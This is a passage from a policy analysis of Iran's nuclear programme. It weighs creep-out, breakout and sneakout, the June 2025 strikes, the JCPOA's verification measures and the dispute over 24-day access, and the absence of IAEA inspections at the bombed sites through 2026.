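Analysts disagree about what Iran wanted from the expansion. Samore thought it wanted both bargaining leverage and technical capacity, since it could trade the steps for sanctions relief or keep the capability if no agreement came. The early record fits bargaining well. Davenport notes that the first breaches mostly resumed activities the deal had limited, and that Iran could quickly undo them. Several later steps, including the 2020 law and the move to 60%, were reactions to particular events. Iran also disconnected IAEA cameras in June 2022 after the agency's board censured it. This pattern looks more like pressure and retaliation than a planned schedule for building a bomb.

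Bargaining explains less of what happened after 2021. Iran could dilute its 60% uranium or send it abroad, but it would still know how to make more. According to Davenport, Iran stalled a nearly finished agreement in August 2022 by demanding an end to the IAEA's investigation of its past nuclear work. Two years later, Davenport judged in the Arms Control Association's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA* that Iran's recent work appeared to be aimed at reaching the threshold of nuclear weapons. By then, Iranian officials were saying they might rethink their nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened their nuclear sites. Eisenstadt calls this latent deterrence, in which a state stockpiles fissile material so that its adversaries fear an attack would push it into building a bomb.

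Others suspected a slow breakout. Ford, a critic of the Biden administration's Iran policy, wrote that Iran should perhaps already count as a "virtual" nuclear weapons state. Eisenstadt acknowledged in 2023 that Iran might already be openly attempting a slow-motion breakout. But Iran enriched uranium to 60% for four years without producing 90%, and US intelligence agencies still thought in 2024 that it was not pursuing nuclear weapons.

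Hedging seems to best explain Iran's behavior in the later years. Iran's purpose mattered a great deal for diplomacy, because a government that wants sanctions relief can be persuaded to make concessions in return. It mattered less for estimating the danger, because Iran could use 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in the same ways whatever its reason for making it.

### Seeing each step without stopping it

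The main problem with creep-out is how to respond to it. The IAEA detected and reported the main steps, even an excess of 2.2 kg of low-enriched uranium, but other governments lacked a proportionate way to react. Nobody would bomb a country over that amount, and the next step also looks small if governments compare it only with the one before.

Governments can instead decide in advance what they will not accept. Samore cites a report that the United States and Israel had informally agreed on two triggers for a "Plan B": enrichment to 90% and work on the weapon itself. Such triggers may deter a state from taking the last step, but they also show it how far it can safely go, and a state that has enriched to 60% has little enrichment work left. Eisenstadt proposed a lower threshold, stockpiling highly enriched uranium, but acknowledged that Iran had already crossed it.

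Iran's steps weakened detection in one respect, because some of them cut monitoring. After February 2021 the IAEA could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, which mattered most for detecting a possible secret plant.

### The strikes of June 2025

In August 2022, Samore predicted that creep-out would become harder to sustain the longer the talks stalled. He expected more sanctions and doubted that the United States and its allies would tolerate even safeguarded production of uranium enriched to 90%. The same year, Davenport warned that Iran could misjudge which activities would provoke an attack.

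Iran continued for almost three more years without enriching uranium to 90%. The IAEA reports that on 12 June 2025 Iran announced plans for better centrifuges at Fordow and a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in before the strikes ended on 24 June. The agency judged from satellite images that the strikes had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, extensively damaged the underground halls there and probably done very significant damage at Fordow.

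Samore was right that other governments' tolerance would run out, but the strikes do not show where its limit was. They came before Iran had taken the step he thought would be too much. The announcement of 12 June is very unlikely to have caused them, since an operation of that size takes more than a day to prepare. The growing stock may have been decisive, but Iran's direct attack on Israel in April 2024 had also changed relations between the two countries. This one case does not establish that a state can safely creep up to 400 kg of 60% uranium and no further.

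The strikes are stronger evidence against latent deterrence. Israel and the United States attacked when Iran's stock was at its largest. The stock did not prevent an attack, though it may have delayed one for years, which nobody can check. After six years of expansion, Iran had also not regained the sanctions relief it had demanded at the start.

It is less clear what the attackers achieved. The strikes interrupted the expansion, but the Arms Control Association had warned in 2024 that strikes would set the programme back only temporarily and might drive Iran to build a bomb. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the attacks began. Afterwards it could not determine where that uranium was, so nobody could show that the strikes had eliminated it.

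## Sneakout: why secret enrichment was judged the harder verification problem

In a 2007 estimate, reproduced in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably make the uranium for a weapon at covert facilities rather than at its declared sites. Acton agreed, and in 2014 he called the American focus on breakout misplaced.

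### Why a secret plant is harder to find

Material accounting would probably reveal a loss from a declared site, but it does not help with a plant that the IAEA does not know about.

Centrifuge plants can also be small. According to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), the wartime American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people and covered 44 acres, while a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (R. Scott Kemp, *International Security*, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help, and that a secret programme would be enormously difficult to detect.

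Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, based this on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that one remaining obstacle was knowing how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed at this.

A small centrifuge plant gives outsiders little to detect. Reactors that make plutonium produce a lot of heat and can leak radioactive gases, as Kemp explains in MIT News' *Explained*. Centrifuges use far less energy than the older gaseous diffusion method, and a centrifuge plant probably would not show up on thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite (Arms Control Wonk, 2015). Escaping UF6 gas does form a distinctive dust, but leaks are rare, and in 2018 Kemp was still hoping to develop sensors sensitive enough to find it. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2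 Aerosols* (2008), Kemp had proposed looking instead for the conversion plants that make UF6.

Inspectors therefore need a lead. Acton points out that they could not inspect every building where Iran might hide something. An op-ed in The Wall Street Journal compared such a search to an Easter egg hunt and argued that Iran would first have to declare all its past and present nuclear work, to give inspectors a baseline.

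The warning time is also unpredictable. Breakout time is useful because other governments can expect to learn of a breakout soon after it starts, but they may have no idea when a sneakout starts. They may have years to respond if they discover the plant during construction, but no time to stop production if they discover it after it has produced enough uranium for several weapons.

### Six states that hid their work

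As historical evidence, Acton lists the six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six secretly did nuclear work that they should have reported, and none openly tried to divert declared material.

The list is good evidence of what states try, but it is weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because it includes only states that the IAEA caught. Safeguards may also partly explain the lack of open diversions. If states avoid declared sites because inspectors are watching, they might use those sites once the inspectors leave.

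### Iran's secret sites and Samore's reply

Iran acquired centrifuge technology in the 1980s and 1990s from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, and hid its early enrichment experiments from the IAEA. Samore writes that Iran's leaders approved the AMAD plan around 1999, a secret project to build five nuclear weapons by 2004, one for an underground test and four for missiles. The plan relied on a secret enrichment plant, now known as Fordow, in tunnels near Qom.

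In August 2002 the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition group, exposed the construction at Natanz. By then Iran was also operating a secret enrichment site at the Kalaye Electric company in Tehran. In 2003 Iran let inspectors into Natanz and suspended most of the AMAD plan. According to Acton, it resumed tunnelling at Fordow in 2006. The United States, Britain and France revealed the Fordow plant in September 2009, before it had begun operating. Of the four facilities where Iran had enriched uranium by 2015, Acton counts three that it had failed to declare properly.

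Samore agrees that a sneakout would be much safer for Iran than a breakout if it stayed secret, but he doubts it would. German intelligence obtained documents on the AMAD plan in 2006, and Israeli operatives took a large archive of them from Iran in 2018. Samore thinks the killings of Iranian scientists and the sabotage of 2021 probably involved agents inside the programme. A secret plant would take years to build, so he expects foreign intelligence agencies to find it before it starts operating.

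Samore and Acton disagree less than they seem to, because Acton is mainly describing what inspectors can find by themselves, while Samore's argument relies on spies and defectors. A state can have trouble keeping a plant secret even when it is very hard for inspectors to detect by themselves. Kemp, who is pessimistic about technical detection, also thinks traditional intelligence has provided the most powerful insights into Iran's programme.

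It is less clear how reassuring Samore's argument should be. Iran's exposures all came before it had made any known weapons-grade uranium, which is a good record. But Iran had been working on centrifuges for about fifteen years before the 2002 exposure. US intelligence agencies also judged in their 2007 estimate that covert enrichment work had probably not restarted by the middle of that year. If Acton's date for the tunnelling is right, the agencies either did not yet know about it or did not count it as enrichment work.

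Iran might also build a new secret plant faster than it built its earlier ones. After getting Pakistani help in 1987, it needed almost twenty years to start its first group of centrifuges at Natanz. By 2022 it was running more than 1,600 advanced centrifuges, so it would no longer have to learn how to make them.

### Mixed routes

The most worrying mixed route is to move partly enriched uranium from a declared site to a hidden plant, because this saves a lot of time. Suppose a small plant needs a year to produce one weapon's worth from natural uranium. By Samore's percentages, it would need about three months if it started with uranium enriched to 4.5%, and a little over a month if it started at 20%.

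If inspectors noticed the loss, other governments would know roughly when the diversion began and how much uranium was gone, but not where to find it.

A state could instead divert centrifuge parts or yellowcake, the uranium concentrate used to make UF6. This would save less enrichment work than diverting enriched uranium, but before the JCPOA inspectors would have found it harder to notice.

### How the JCPOA dealt with secret sites

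The JCPOA's negotiators tried to make it hard for Iran to supply a secret plant. A statement by 77 nonproliferation specialists, quoted in Physics Today's *Experts say Iran nuclear agreement is sufficiently verifiable*, describes monitoring of the whole supply chain.

| What a secret plant would need | What the JCPOA provided | How Iran might still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Monitoring of mining and milling for 25 years | By finding an undeclared source |
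| Centrifuges | Monitoring of manufacturing sites for 20 years | By making parts in a secret workshop |
| Imported equipment | A procurement channel to oversee nuclear-related imports | By smuggling, or making the equipment at home |
| A hidden site | The Additional Protocol, and a 24-day limit on access disputes | By leaving inspectors without a lead |

Iran could try to evade any of these measures, but Acton argues that each attempt would give others another chance to catch it. The procurement channel also made intelligence easier to use. If a foreign intelligence agency found that Iran had imported a listed item without declaring it, the import itself was evidence of secret nuclear work that the agency could pass to the IAEA.

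Kemp's research suggests the procurement channel was the weakest of these measures, since a state can build basic centrifuges without export-controlled materials. Monitoring the uranium was probably more useful, because even a plant with basic centrifuges needs uranium.

In 2014, Acton had asked for more. He wanted inspectors to take environmental samples from any publicly accessible place, monitor the non-nuclear materials used in making UF6, and interview scientists without minders. His 2015 defence of the deal mentions none of these measures. The IAEA did use the Additional Protocol, making at least 60 visits to places outside Iran's declared programme by mid-2018, according to MIT News.

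These measures lasted for much less time than planned, since Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol about five years after the deal took effect.

### The dispute over 24 days

The access rules caused the most heated argument. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at an undeclared site, it had to explain its concerns to Iran before requesting access. According to Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*, Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle a dispute, the Joint Commission had another seven, and Iran then had three days to comply. If Iran still refused on day 25, it would be violating the deal and could face renewed sanctions. The Additional Protocol alone sets no deadline for resolving such a dispute.

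Critics had expected faster access. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and one of the negotiators, said in April 2015 that the United States expected "anytime, anywhere" inspections. A few weeks before the deal was concluded, Heinonen (2015) argued in *Verifying a Final Nuclear Deal with Iran* that access should not depend on a dispute process.

Acton replied that a 24-day delay would not significantly affect inspectors' ability to find undeclared nuclear activities. Inspectors wipe surfaces to collect tiny traces of nuclear material, which can remain for years. The IAEA found such traces at Iran's Kalaye site and at the site of a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, although Iran had tried to clean up Kalaye after its exposure and Syria had tried to clean up the reactor site. Acton thought that a perfect clean-up, if it was possible, would take many months. The Arms Control Association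 likewise argues that no state could be confident of removing every trace, because laboratories can detect billionths of a gram of nuclear material.

Heinonen, by contrast, cited Kalaye in The New York Times' *Experts Question Verification Process in Iran Deal* (2015) as a case in which Iran had successfully hidden evidence, because it kept inspectors out for weeks while it removed the equipment and renovated the building. Both men have a point. The traces showed that nuclear material had been there, which helped establish a violation, but inspectors can learn much less about the scale of the work from traces in an empty room than from seeing the machines.

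The critics had a stronger case about weapons work. Hot Air's *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged* (2015) quotes Heinonen conceding that Iran could not erase a sizable facility in three weeks without leaving traces. He worried more about smaller jobs, such as making uranium components for a weapon, but the samples are good at detecting work with uranium. Albright gave better examples to Gordon, who wrote the Times article. He cited experiments with high explosives and a small workshop for making centrifuges. Neither has to involve uranium, so Acton's argument about traces does not apply to them.

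So the 24 days probably mattered little for finding secret enrichment, but could have mattered a good deal for finding some other work. Even immediate access would have helped only if inspectors knew where to go, and leads on weapons work are scarce. Kemp thinks the assembly of a weapon is nearly impossible to detect. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted that information about such work is so hard to get that analysts do not treat a lack of it as an intelligence gap.

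### No inspectors at the bombed sites

The case for worrying more about sneakout than breakout depended on inspectors being present at the declared sites. They have not returned to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the only Iranian facility the IAEA has inspected since the bombing is the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors learn nothing there about the missing material.

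Inspections seemed more likely in June 2026, when the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation ruled out visits to the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access at a UN Security Council meeting in October, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that more nuclear facilities had been hit in the war that began on 28 February.

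By November, Iran was refusing even to discuss monitoring while the US president threatened further attacks. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its information confidential. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026), from Iranian state media, reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency said blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit. Its fear of attack is reasonable after its sites were bombed in two wars, but it also benefits from keeping its enemies uncertain about what survived.

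News reports still put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, the IAEA's estimate for June 2025, but nobody has verified that figure since. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Some of it could therefore be elsewhere. The full stock could supply about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, so about a tenth of it would be enough for one.

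### A declared plant that inspectors cannot locate

Inspectors had planned to visit the new Isfahan enrichment plant on 13 June 2025, the day after Iran declared it, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location, its status, or whether it contains nuclear material, and Iran has not shown it the design plans. Diplomats say they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. If they and Grossi are both right, the plant and much of the 60% uranium are in the same complex.

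None of the three terms quite fits this plant. Iran has declared it, so a race to make weapons-grade uranium there would formally be a breakout rather than a sneakout. But Samore's accounts of breakout and creep-out both assume that the IAEA monitors the site, which it cannot do here.

In practice the plant is closest to a sneakout site, because no inspector would see what Iran did there. The important difference from the secret Fordow plant is that the IAEA already knows this plant exists and which city it is near, and intelligence agencies know where to look. Inspectors don't have permission to go in, however. Nothing the IAEA has reported shows that Iran has enriched any uranium there.
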